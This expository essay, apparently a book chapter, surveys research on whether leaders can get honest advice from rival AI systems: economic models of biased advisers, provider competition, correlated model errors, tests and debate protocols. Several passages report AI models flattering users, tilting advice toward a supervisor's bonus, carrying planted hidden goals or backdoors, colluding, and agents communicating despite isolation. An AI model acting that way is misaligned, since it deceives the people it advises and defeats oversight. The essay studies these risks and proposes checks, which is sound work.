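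Say the need is 50,000 doses and the medical officer claims 60,000. If 60,000 were true, the official would want 50,000 and would prefer anything between 40,000 and 60,000 to the medical officer's figure, so the leader ignores any proposal in that range. But the official can propose 40,000, which is exactly what he wants when the need is 50,000, and the leader accepts it. By exaggerating, the medical officer ends up with 10,000 fewer doses than are needed. Had he truthfully said 50,000, the leader would have considered only a proposal of 30,000 or less. The official wants 40,000, so 30,000 is no better for him than 50,000. He would have stayed silent, and the leader would have ordered the right amount.

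The threat fails near the bottom of the scale. If the need is 10,000 and the medical officer says 18,000, a credible correction would have to be below zero. Krishna and Morgan proved that experts never reveal the whole truth when each speaks once in turn, though they may in a longer debate that allows rebuttal.

A second hawk helped the sceptical president by searching for evidence again. A second expert with the same bias is useless here, because two medical officers who know the same figure and want the same thing have nothing to add to one another. Other models give different answers. In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, where the leader delegates, a second expert can help even if he is as biased as the first, or more so, and the leader prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones. In the model of loyal advisers and rivals by Migrow and colleagues, adding an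 adviser could tempt the existing one to lie. Appointing opponents is therefore good advice only for some ways of consulting people.

Marco Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) reaches a more optimistic conclusion because it considers decisions with more than one part. Suppose a leader must decide how many ships and aircraft to buy. The admiral wants too many ships but agrees with her about aircraft, and the air chief wants too many aircraft but agrees with her about ships. She should ask the admiral about aircraft and the air chief about ships. Battaglini showed that she can usually get the full truth this way even from very biased experts, provided their biases point in different directions. This method can fail under a fixed budget, because the admiral then has a reason to understate the need for aircraft.

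### Why advocates search harder

The advisers in these examples already have their information or find it by luck. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked who would do the work of finding it. In their model, the leader can't see how hard an adviser has looked and can reward him only according to the decision that follows.

Suppose an official investigates a proposed airport and gets credit when his findings change government policy. He finds a good argument for building it. If he keeps looking and finds an equally good argument against, the two cancel out, policy stays the same, and he looks no different from an official who did no investigating. So he stops after the first argument. If one official gets credit when the government builds the airport and another when it doesn't, each has a reason to keep investigating, but also a reason to hide whatever hurts his side.

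This argument for rivalry is weaker for AI advisers. An aide can tell one system to look for evidence on both sides and can often see which documents it opened, so the leader depends less on partisans being motivated to do the research.

### Advisers who commit in advance

A drug company that has registered a clinical trial must publish the result, but it chose which trial to run. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow modelled this kind of adviser in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). The adviser chooses how to investigate, everyone can see his choice, and he can't distort the result.

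Gentzkow and Kamenica then studied several such advisers at once in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017). An adviser can add to what the others reveal but can't take any of it back. The outcome is stable only when no adviser would gain by revealing more, and each added adviser is one more who might. Gentzkow and Kamenica concluded that competition can't leave the leader knowing less, as long as any adviser acting alone can add whatever information he likes to what the others have revealed.

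Fei Li and Peter Norman showed in *On Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Senders* (2018) that the conclusion can fail if the advisers speak in turn, can't tie their investigations to one another's, or choose at random between strategies. Advisers in a cabinet meeting do speak in turn, and an early speaker may hold something back because he expects that sharing it would provoke a later speaker into revealing even more.

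### Competition among AI providers

A released AI model is like an adviser who has committed in advance, because its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed until the company changes them. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) used this similarity to ask whether several AI systems, each with goals that differ from a person's, could give her the same benefit as a perfectly aligned adviser, one that wants exactly what she wants.

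Their game has four steps:

1. Several AI providers release models at the same time. Each model follows a conversation rule, which fixes how it will reply at every point in a conversation, given what it knows.
2. The user sees how all the models behave and decides how to question them.
3. A particular situation arises. She knows some things about it, and the models know others.
4. She talks to the models in separate, private conversations and then acts. Everyone's payoff depends on her action and on the true state of the world.

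The outcome is an equilibrium if no provider could do better by releasing a different model while the others kept theirs. The central assumption is the convex-hull condition, which the paper calls market alignment. The user's goals have to lie close to some weighted average of the providers' goals:

|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

This must hold for every action *a* and every state of the world *y*. Here *u* is the user's payoff, *U*₁ to *U*ₖ are the payoffs of the *k* providers, the weights *w* are zero or more and add up to 1, *c* is a constant, and *ε* is the size of the mismatch. No single provider has to share the user's goals.

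Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with a doctor who consults AI systems built or sponsored by drug companies. Each company prefers better treatment, other things being equal, but also wants her to prescribe its own drug. Because a sale for one company is a lost sale for another, the biases cancel out when averaged if every relevant company takes part.

A made-up example shows why that helps her. For any given patient, one of two drugs is worth 0.7 and the other 0.5, and each drug is the better one half the time. Each company values a prescription at its worth to the patient, plus 0.2 if the doctor chose the company's own drug and minus 0.2 if she chose the rival's. So each company always prefers its own drug, even for patients who would do better on the other. But the average of the two companies' payoffs equals the doctor's payoff.

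Suppose neither model tells her anything useful and she prescribes the first company's drug to everybody. Her patients average 0.6, the first company gets 0.8 and the second gets 0.4. If the second company released a truthful model, she would prescribe the better drug every time and both companies would get 0.7. The second company gains by telling the truth, so keeping her ignorant is not an equilibrium. The general proof works the same way. The doctor's payoff is a weighted average of the companies' payoffs, with weights she doesn't need to know, so if the truth raises her payoff, it must raise at least one company's payoff too.

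The cancelling fails for options that no provider sells. Suppose physiotherapy is worth 0.6 to some patients, either drug is worth 0.5 to them, and each company loses 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes physiotherapy. If she splits these patients evenly between the drugs, each company's average payoff is 0.5. If she learns about physiotherapy and prescribes it, each company's payoff falls to 0.4, so neither gains by having its model mention it.

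### The three guarantees

Collina and colleagues prove three results, which ask different things of the user.

Suppose a perfectly aligned model could lead the leader to her best action. If she questions the available models as well as possible and draws the right conclusions, then in every equilibrium she does almost as well as she would with that aligned model, falling short by at most 2*ε*.

A less calculating user also gets a guarantee. She honestly reports her current estimate of each option's value in every round of the conversation, and at the end she usually, but not always, picks the option that looks best. The formula for her shortfall has extra terms for her imperfect estimates and occasional poor choices. The guarantee also requires that her information and the models' overlap, so that learning one makes the other less useful. In principle this user is much more like a real leader,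 but the formula is a very loose worst-case bound. With two options, getting the guaranteed error in their values down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% reliability, would take about 120 trillion rounds. Real conversations might settle far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The third result needs no assumptions about the information. The user tries out all the models, picks the one that serves her best on average, and uses only that one. Her shortfall is again at most 2*ε*, because whenever she is doing badly, at least one provider would gain by winning her back with a more helpful model. Rivalry protects her even though she never hears two opinions on the same question, because the providers competed before she made her choice. This result fits the finance minister who always takes one adviser's recommendations, provided she chose him after a real trial and could still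 switch.

### A judge who gets nothing from two advisers

An appendix to the paper shows that the convex-hull condition achieves nothing by itself. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. She gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. A prosecutor gets 2 if the judge convicts a guilty person, 1 if she convicts an innocent one and 0 for an acquittal. A defence lawyer gets 2 if the judge acquits an innocent person, 1 if she acquits a guilty one and 0 for a conviction. The two lawyers' payoffs always add up to the judge's, so the condition holds exactly.

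Suppose each lawyer plans his reports as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge who knows only the prior odds will convict. The defence lawyer commits to reporting "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. When the judge hears "innocent", guilt and innocence are equally likely, and she acquits. Her average payoff is 5/3, compared with 2 if she knew the full truth.

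The judge would also have got 5/3 by ignoring both lawyers and convicting everyone. But the prosecutor has no reason to stay silent once he takes the defence lawyer's reports into account. Telling the whole truth would double his payoff from 2/3 to 4/3, and calling nearly every innocent defendant guilty as well would bring it close to 5/3. The defence lawyer would then gain by revealing more. The lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's, so whenever she gets less than 2, at least one of them would gain from telling the whole truth. When each lawyer plans around the other's reports, the judge therefore gets the full 2 in any equilibrium.

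A head of government who consults three commercial chatbots may be much closer to the judge with the oblivious lawyers. The companies compete hard for customers, but they train their models for hundreds of millions of people and don't design them to correct one another's advice to one president. Her staff could create some of the missing rivalry by showing each system the others' answers and asking for objections, but this wouldn't change the systems' underlying aims.

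### Do AI systems surround a person's goals?

Most of the experiments in the paper test the convex-hull condition. In one, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini play an ordinary person judging 1,000 moral scenarios, then made 100 imperfect copies by rewording its instructions. The best weighted mix of the copies had about 52% less squared error than the best single copy. In a similar test on real people's average film ratings, the reduction was 71–75%. A plain average did badly, and for the films it was worse than the best single copy. The best mixes used roughly 18 to 26 of the 100 copies.

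Collina and colleagues also compared Americans' answers to Pew opinion polls with those of nine language models. The best mix of models again matched a person's opinions better than any single model did, and the match generally improved with more models. But advisers made by rewording one prompt 100 times have far more similar interests than rival drug companies do, and a model's survey answers are weak evidence of what it would try to make a leader do.

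The researchers simulated the competition itself with small tables of payoffs for up to six providers, not with language models holding conversations. The user always did at least as well as the theory guaranteed. In most cases, much of the gain came from adding a second provider. Nobody has yet shown that commercial AI companies behave like the providers in the tables.

### Heads of government and the assumptions

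These theorems assume the user knows how every model behaves. A president doesn't, and she can't learn it from experience if she decides on war once or twice in a career. Her staff could test the models on past crises, but the history books in the models' training data already describe how those crises ended. Companies also update their models and the hidden instructions that go with them. Collina and colleagues accept that fixed rules may describe AI systems less well as the systems come to remember more and adapt over time. Cheap talk might then describe them better, and its results for rival advisers are much less reassuring.

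The theory also requires each provider to act alone. Collusion is less of a danger when the convex-hull condition holds exactly, because the weighted average of the companies' payoffs is then the user's own, so they can't all gain by hiding the truth. A secret deal would need side payments, or an interest that the companies share and the leader doesn't. For example, if a prime minister asks five chatbots whether to tax or license AI companies, all their makers have a stake on the same side, and no weighting of the five will match her goals. The theory is therefore weakest on the questions where the industry has most to gain. Whether AI systems would collude or make the same mistakes is a separate question.

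The theorems also require the user's goals to be settled before she starts. In the city-budget experiment described earlier, people moved towards a slanted chatbot's position as they talked to it. If a conversation can change what the leader wants, a provider could win by changing her goals instead of telling her the truth, and the theorems don't cover that case.

Finally, the providers have to care about what she decides. A company that only wants her subscription has no stake in whether she sends troops, and competing with it gives the other companies no reason to be frank about the war.

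### When a model knows its user

Heads of government use the same AI providers as each other and everyone else. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to many users with different goals. It compares providers that can tailor a model to each user with providers that must offer everyone the same model.

Users can do better when providers tailor their models to each user. With tailoring, if each user's goals are close to a weighted mix of what the providers want from that user, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as they would with an aligned model. This remains true when providers that don't fit the condition join the market. If each provider offers one model to all users, the same condition allows an equilibrium in which nobody learns anything.

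In a hypothetical case, two AI companies advise two rival governments. Each company would gain 0.25 if its own government learned the truth and acted on it, but 0.75 if the other government stayed ignorant and did nothing. Both governments use the same public models, so informing one informs both. A company therefore gains 0.25 by telling the truth and 0.75 by saying nothing useful. Both companies stay silent, and both governments are worse off. If the companies could speak to each government separately, their silence would no longer be stable.

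The benchmark in these results includes only what the relevant providers all know. An aide who gives each AI system a different department's records may well learn more, but the guarantee would cover only the facts the systems have in common, because no competitor can reveal a fact that only one system has.

Personalised models can also choose which true facts to show each person. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, studied companies and political campaigns that use personal data this way. Senders and audiences can both benefit, but the effects depend on how much the senders compete and how wary the audience is. A leader with a tailored adviser therefore needs to be as sceptical as the president who noticed what her hawkish adviser had left out.

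### Human advisers who plan around the AI

An AI system may also change what a leader's human advisers tell her. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) describes an adviser who knows that the decision-maker may ask a chatbot for a second opinion and who can predict the chatbot's answer. He shifts his own advice in the opposite direction to compensate.

Suppose a minister's first guess at a budget is 50 and her adviser also thinks it should be 50, but the chatbot will recommend 70. When she consults everyone, she gives her own guess a quarter of the weight, her adviser's figure a quarter and the chatbot's half. If the adviser knows she always asks the chatbot, he recommends 10, and her final figure is 50. If he knows she never asks, he recommends 50. If she asks half the time, his best recommendation is 42, and her final figure is 46 without the chatbot and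 58 with it.

The mathematics is the same whether the adviser is trying to protect her from a bad chatbot or pursuing a target that suits him. If he knows for certain whether she consults a predictable AI, he can steer her final figure to his own target, so the second opinion does not protect her. His power depends on her taking his figure at face value, and an extreme target would reveal what he is doing. If the chatbot's figure is 70, for example, he would have to recommend minus 10 to bring her final figure down to 45.

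The adviser has the most trouble when he can't tell whether the minister will consult the chatbot. With these weights, his loss is greatest if she consults it about two-thirds of the time. Questions whose answers he can't predict also limit him. So a minister who distrusts her adviser should keep him uncertain. If she trusts him, she should show him the chatbot's answer, because hiding it would only make his honest corrections less accurate.

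Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game in which 69 people played city managers and received advice labelled as coming from an official AI system, a personal AI or a human expert. When both AI sources gave advice, participants gave their own first judgement about a third of the weight. Their final forecasts were more accurate on average when the official advice was shifted to offset the personal AI's error than when it was not, though errors remained. The researchers wrote all the advice beforehand, so the game tested how people combine advice, not whether real advisers would distort it.

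## Whether rival AI advisers are independent of one another

In theory, competition among AI providers protects a leader only if the providers don't collude. In practice, avoiding collusion isn't enough. AI advisers that never communicate may still give her the same wrong answer because they learned from the same material, lean towards what she wants to hear or serve the same owner.

### What agreement is worth

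Suppose a leader asks three advisers a yes-or-no question, and each adviser is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. All three agree about half the time, and when they do, they are right 98.5% of the time.

If the advisers always err together, both figures fall to 80%. She hears one opinion three times, and their agreement tells her nothing.

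If the advisers' errors are independent, the majority in a two-to-one split is right 80% of the time, the same as a single adviser. Only unanimity makes the leader surer than one adviser would, and correlated errors make unanimity more common and less reliable.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection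 between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared each of 130 models with models of similar ability from other developers. More capable models' mistakes overlapped more, even after accounting for the overlap their accuracy would produce by chance. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. For example, a large Alibaba model judged a smaller Alibaba model 71% correct and a Meta model 67% correct, although the two judged models had scored 41% and 51% respectively on a multiple-choice version of the test. An AI custodian might therefore favour whichever adviser most resembles it.

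Those models are now old, but newer ones are no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means the models always err together. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

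A standard formula turns a correlation *ρ* among *n* advisers into an equivalent number of independent ones, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). For these three models it gives about 1.4. To see what such a correlation would do to the leader's three advisers, suppose that they share a single answer on 56% of questions and answer separately on the rest:

| Correlation between errors | Majority is right | Right when all three agree |
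|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 98.5% |
| 0.56 | 84.2% | 85.4% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |

A leader who assumes the advisers are independent expects a unanimous panel to be wrong about one time in 65. With a correlation of 0.56, a unanimous panel is wrong about one time in seven.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same pattern with nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, while ten people judging the same sentences were equivalent to between four and six. The study counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous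 sentences.

Forecasting is closer to what leaders ask about. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three older models 568 questions from Metaculus and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This measure exaggerates how much the models share faults, because two people who give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads also have perfectly correlated errors, though neither has made a mistake. More worryingly, all three models overestimated the chance that the event in question would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A president who asked them whether a neighbour would invade might have received three exaggerated warnings.

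These tests all have right answers, but many of the questions leaders need advice on do not. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wenger and Kenett in which models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. If that also holds for policy, a leader who asks three systems for options may get roughly the same list from each.

### Is it only that some questions are hard?

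Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that these measurements depend on how much the researcher expects independent models to agree. Two students who have never met will both pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones, so their results will look correlated. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases models agreed slightly less than expected. Garg also co-wrote the paper by Kim and colleagues, whose data this one re-examines.

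But the only evidence of difficulty was how many models got each question wrong, so a blind spot that every model shares looks like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the similarities among them disappeared. The similarities reappeared when they added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

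Two of the 2026 studies measured difficulty in other ways. Kohli measured it by how much people disagreed, which accounted for only 7 to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main set of questions. Hossain and colleagues measured it by the failures of weaker models, and accounting for this hardly changed the correlation among leading models. Difficulty is therefore probably not the whole explanation. Mistakes in the answer key may also contribute, because good models that answer correctly are all marked wrong on the same questions. If 3% of the key were wrong, that would account for over a third of the errors of a judge scored as right 92% of the time.

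Three advisers who give the same wrong answer because a question is hard mislead a leader as much as three who give it because they learned from the same teacher. But the cause matters when she tries to fix the problem, because changing suppliers won't make a hard question easier.

### Why the errors overlap

If rival AI advisers are not independent, the most likely causes are shared data and shared methods. Every large developer trains its models on much of the public internet, most use the same basic architecture, and most then adjust their models using human ratings of their answers. Developers also train models on text or ratings produced by other models, which can pass one model's mistakes on to another.

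Researchers know less about how much each cause contributes. Goel and colleagues found that the overlap in errors grew faster with ability among models trained to follow instructions, and that a different architecture might not be enough to remove it. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small models further on people's preferences, the models' errors became slightly less correlated, so that step alone doesn't explain the pattern. They also trained one small model twice from different random starting points. The two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, lower than the correlation among the flagship models of three rival companies.

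Some errors that AI models share may come from people. Spiro compared forecasts by subject and found that, before ChatGPT launched, human forecasters had biases closely resembling those of the models. The comparison covers only five subject areas, but if the resemblance holds, adding a human adviser would not remove every shared bias.

### Advice that leans towards the listener

The leader can cause correlated errors herself. Chatbots tend towards sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear, and if every chatbot on a panel leans towards the answer she hopes for, their answers will match for that reason.

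In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026), Egorov and Sonin, the economists who modelled dictators and their viziers, analyse an AI that knows more than the person it advises. Its objective rewards both accuracy and how well off the person feels, so the AI tilts its advice towards what the person would like to believe. A person who doesn't expect this mistakes the tilt for information.

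A wary listener can correct for the predictable part of the tilt but still learns less, because the AI's messages depend less on the facts. Suppose a leader hopes a war will be short. If the AI always gives an estimate four months too low, she can add four months. But if it says "under a year" whether its real estimate is ten months or twenty, she can't tell which estimate it made.

In the model, better-informed people get less tilted advice, so a leader gains by studying a question before she asks it. The tilt does the most damage when what she wants differs from what she believes, for example when she wants a short war but suspects a long one.

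An AI may also favour the person it reports to even without any hint of what that person wants. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut research or marketing. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if the company reached a profit target, and the cut could be enough to reach it. Two sentences in the instructions specified whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and every version included an instruction to be objective.

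Models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the company was about to miss the target than when it was safely above it. The increase was 4.3 points for models reporting to the auditor and 3.5 for those reporting to the board. The target made no difference in a comparison purchase that could not affect the bonus.

Only five of the eight models tested showed a significant effect when they reported to the chief executive, and several of the models were small or already old. The gap between the chief executive and auditor conditions, which is the best measure of loyalty, was 3.8 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.065). A follow-up with four of the models is more convincing. The bonus changed their responses by 12.2 points when it belonged to their supervisor and by 4.2 points when it belonged to another executive.

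The result suggests that it may matter whom a leader's AI advisers report to. If a chief of staff sets up all three systems and receives their answers, any loyalty they have may be to the chief of staff, and all three would then lean the same way. An aide could instead tell one system that it reports to the treasury and another that it reports to the defence ministry. Their leanings might then differ, much as those of departments do in George's system, but an effect of a few points would be too small to make them real rivals.

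### Does sycophancy change decisions?

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against the worry about sycophancy. Its experiment covered 30 kinds of decision, including investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers. The 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning, some of them talked to a chatbot, and then they all decided.

The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after chatting than people who had no chat. People who chatted also did slightly better on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers beforehand, and 82% predicted the opposite.

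The most likely explanation is that even a flattering chatbot mentions facts and objections that people had missed. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the effect shrank, but people's choices were still no further apart than without a chat. Without that instruction, the chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models from eight companies.

This is a strong result for ordinary decisions with modest stakes. But a head of government may hold a view more firmly, return to the same chatbot for months, and have staff who want to please her, and the experiment didn't test any of those conditions.

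The result is also less reassuring about control than about flattery. A genuine choice depends on the leader's own values, and if leaders with opposite values move closer together after consulting the same system, those values may be affecting their choices less. That does no harm if the leaders have only learned the same facts. But the convergence was about as strong on questions of taste and morality as on questions with a correct answer, so the chatbot may also have been moving people's judgements towards a common position.

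### Shared suppliers and hidden loyalties

A government that wants rival AI advisers has few companies to choose from. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, lists the main American suppliers. In August 2025 the agency that buys for the federal government signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. That year the Pentagon also signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. Congressional offices mostly use the same commercial products. Officials who think they are checking one another's analysis may therefore be consulting the same system.

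The commentary describes three ways a model could serve someone else: a general ideological slant, a backdoor that makes it misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, or a secret loyalty that leads it to advance one actor's interests whenever it can. It cites no deployed model with a secret loyalty, but it cites an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. The auditors who found the goal had the model's weights and training data, while a team that could only ask the model questions failed to find it. A leader's staff would normally be limited to asking questions too.

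Using AI systems from rival makers gives some protection. Google has no reason to make its models loyal to OpenAI, so if one system repeatedly favours its maker, comparing it with the others may well reveal the bias. This protection fails when the systems are loyal to the government itself. AI companies depend on the executive branch for contracts, export licences and lenient competition policy, so they all have a reason to anticipate what it wants. The main concern in the commentary is that a president could end up with loyal models in every office, including those of Congress. Such a president would have no way to hear unwelcome facts, even though the arrangement might look like control.

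The commentary proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, because the bodies that now test models for the government all belong to the executive branch. Such an evaluator would do more for legislators than for a president, but a president who wants honest advice would benefit too.

### Whether AI systems would collude

Advisers who coordinate are worse than advisers who happen to make the same mistakes, because they can adapt when the leader tries to catch them. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people can prevent such coordination by design, even among AI systems far more capable than people. The engineer Eric Drexler restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), and he recalls Marvin Minsky urging him to publish the idea around 1990.

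Drexler doesn't assume that any single system is trustworthy. He argues that a conspiracy needs every member to keep to it, and that its members must know a good deal about one another. People can build groups of AI systems in which both are hard. Some systems propose answers and others earn credit for finding faults in them, and any one critic can expose the deception. A leader's panel would meet only some of his conditions:

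| What makes collusion difficult | A typical panel of AI advisers |
|---|---|
| Many systems | Three or four |
| One defector can ruin the plan | True if the leader sees every answer |
| Different histories and opposed goals | Similar training, and no opposed goals unless an aide assigns them |
| Little communication | True unless an aide or a shared network connects them |
| One-off decisions that others can't observe | Repeated questions, sometimes with memory of earlier ones |
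| Little shared knowledge of the situation | All know roughly who is asking and why |

Critics reply that systems much smarter than their overseers would find a way to cooperate if they all gained by it. They might not even need to communicate, since each could work out what the others would do. Cooperation is especially hard to prevent among copies of one model, because one copy has little reason to expose another. Models also learn from much the same text, so it is hard to keep them from knowing about one another.

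Drexler replies that he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an arrangement that fails doesn't refute him. He would count copies of an AI as a single source and use critics that are not copies. This fairly answers the claim that collusion is inevitable, but the leader's staff still have to find an arrangement that works. Some people who accept his argument about large groups of AI systems doubt that it applies to two very capable systems arguing without constraints, which is close to how AI debate works.

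METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found in August that roughly 1,200 AI agents had communicated with one another despite arrangements intended to isolate them. An aide who tries to keep AI advisers separate should therefore check that they aren't communicating.

### Making a panel more independent

Buying AI advisers from different makers is the obvious remedy for shared errors, but it is the least effective one. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the panel went from being equivalent to 2.2 independent votes to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same questions. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three models from Google alone. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) similarly could not distinguish related small models from unrelated ones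 by their errors on rough numerical estimates. Using different makers is still worthwhile as protection against one company's loyalties.

AI advisers are more independent of one another when they are trained differently. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small ones with downloadable weights. Adding five small models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, up from 1.9. But the larger panel was less accurate on that test than GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone, at 91.5% against 93.3%, although it did better on a second test. A leader needs advisers who are accurate as well as independent, and a human expert may be the easiest one to find.

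Giving each system different records, much as Roosevelt's rival advisers had different staffs and contacts, also guards against errors in the briefing. If an intelligence file contains one forged report, three systems that read the whole file may all be misled by it. The aide should collect each system's answer before letting any of them read all the records.

AI advisers should each commit to an answer before seeing the others' answers, because a single misleading message can sway a panel's majority. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), six models checked harmless material for danger, first alone and then after reading a wrong verdict that seemed to come from a colleague. The models' average false alarm rate rose from 56.5% to 87.5%, and the rate for their majority verdict rose from 43% to 100%. Asking the advisers to criticise one another after they have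 committed to their answers is still useful.

A leader can also avoid letting a simple majority of the panel decide. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Li and Hai's *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that shared errors set a minimum error rate that adding voters can't lower. It also reports that, across 174,384 votes by 28 models, adjusting the number of votes needed for approval according to which mistake was worse cut losses by about 16% compared with a simple majority. When a decision can't be reversed, a leader might reasonably treat a single dissenting system as a reason to investigate.

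The most practical test is for an aide to plant one known mistake, such as a wrong troop figure or a false assumption about an ally, in each of 100 old briefings and record which systems flag it. If three systems each miss 20 of the mistakes and their errors are independent, about one mistake will get past all three. If about twelve do, their errors are as correlated as those of the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate shared mistakes, though their examples are ready-made questions rather than briefings.

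An aide can test an AI for sycophancy by asking it the same question several times with different stated wishes and beliefs. Egorov and Sonin show that varying the wishes and beliefs separately can reveal how much the AI's answers depend on the facts, even when nobody can change the facts.

Planted errors reveal only the kinds of mistake the aide thought to plant. If the aide and the models share an assumption, perhaps because both learned it from the same books and newspapers, neither will notice that the test leaves it out. The test may also miss a hidden loyalty, because the loyalty might affect only the decisions that matter to whoever instilled it.

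## Whether a leader can judge between AI advisers

AI advisers that seldom make the same mistakes will sometimes disagree, and a leader must then decide which of them is right about something she understands less well than they do. Machiavelli thought an unwise prince could not do this. AI debate is an attempt to organise the disagreement so that a judge who knows little can still see who is right.

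### How AI debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method for training AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to mark. It has five steps:

1. Two systems see the same question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
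5. One system's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by helping its opponent.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person who asks two AI systems where to go on holiday and judges their answers. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so she leans towards it. The first system then points out that her passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. She knew neither fact, but she can follow each step. The exchange ends when one system has no further argument that would change her mind.

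The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, both systems do best by telling the truth, because a lie gives the opponent an easy win. Irving and colleagues accepted that only experiments could show whether it holds in a particular setting.

Debates can be short because the systems follow only the part of the argument where they disagree. Suppose one system says that a defence ministry's 1,024 contracts cost £8 billion in total, and the other says the figure is higher. The first must give a total for each half of the contracts. If the £8 billion figure is false, at least one of these totals is false too, and the second system says which. After ten rounds of halving, they disagree about the cost of a single contract, which the minister can look up.

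Irving and colleagues used a similar procedure, for counting prime numbers, to illustrate a theorem. A judge who can only check answers she is given can solve problems in the class NP. If two perfect debaters argue in front of her, she can solve problems in the larger class PSPACE, which includes working out who should win a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. An amateur who can't tell whether a professional's move is good can still see who won the game. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy, since real systems don't play perfectly. In their only experiment, the judge was a program rather than a person. It identified handwritten digits from six pixels and was right 59.4% of the time, or 88.9% when two rival programs chose the pixels to persuade it.

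Debate between AI systems was proposed as a way to train a system, which people would then simply ask questions. A leader would instead stage a debate when she had a decision to make, probably with commercial systems that nobody had trained this way.

Debate also needs evidence that the debaters can't fake. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. A dispute about what a foreign ruler privately intends has much the same problem.

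### Arguments too long to check

The main theoretical obstacle to the debate method emerged in trials on physics questions, with humans as debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but not which step contained the error.

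If a case for a military operation has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one. The honest opponent can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument with 1,000 steps, so the judge sees almost the same exchange in both cases.

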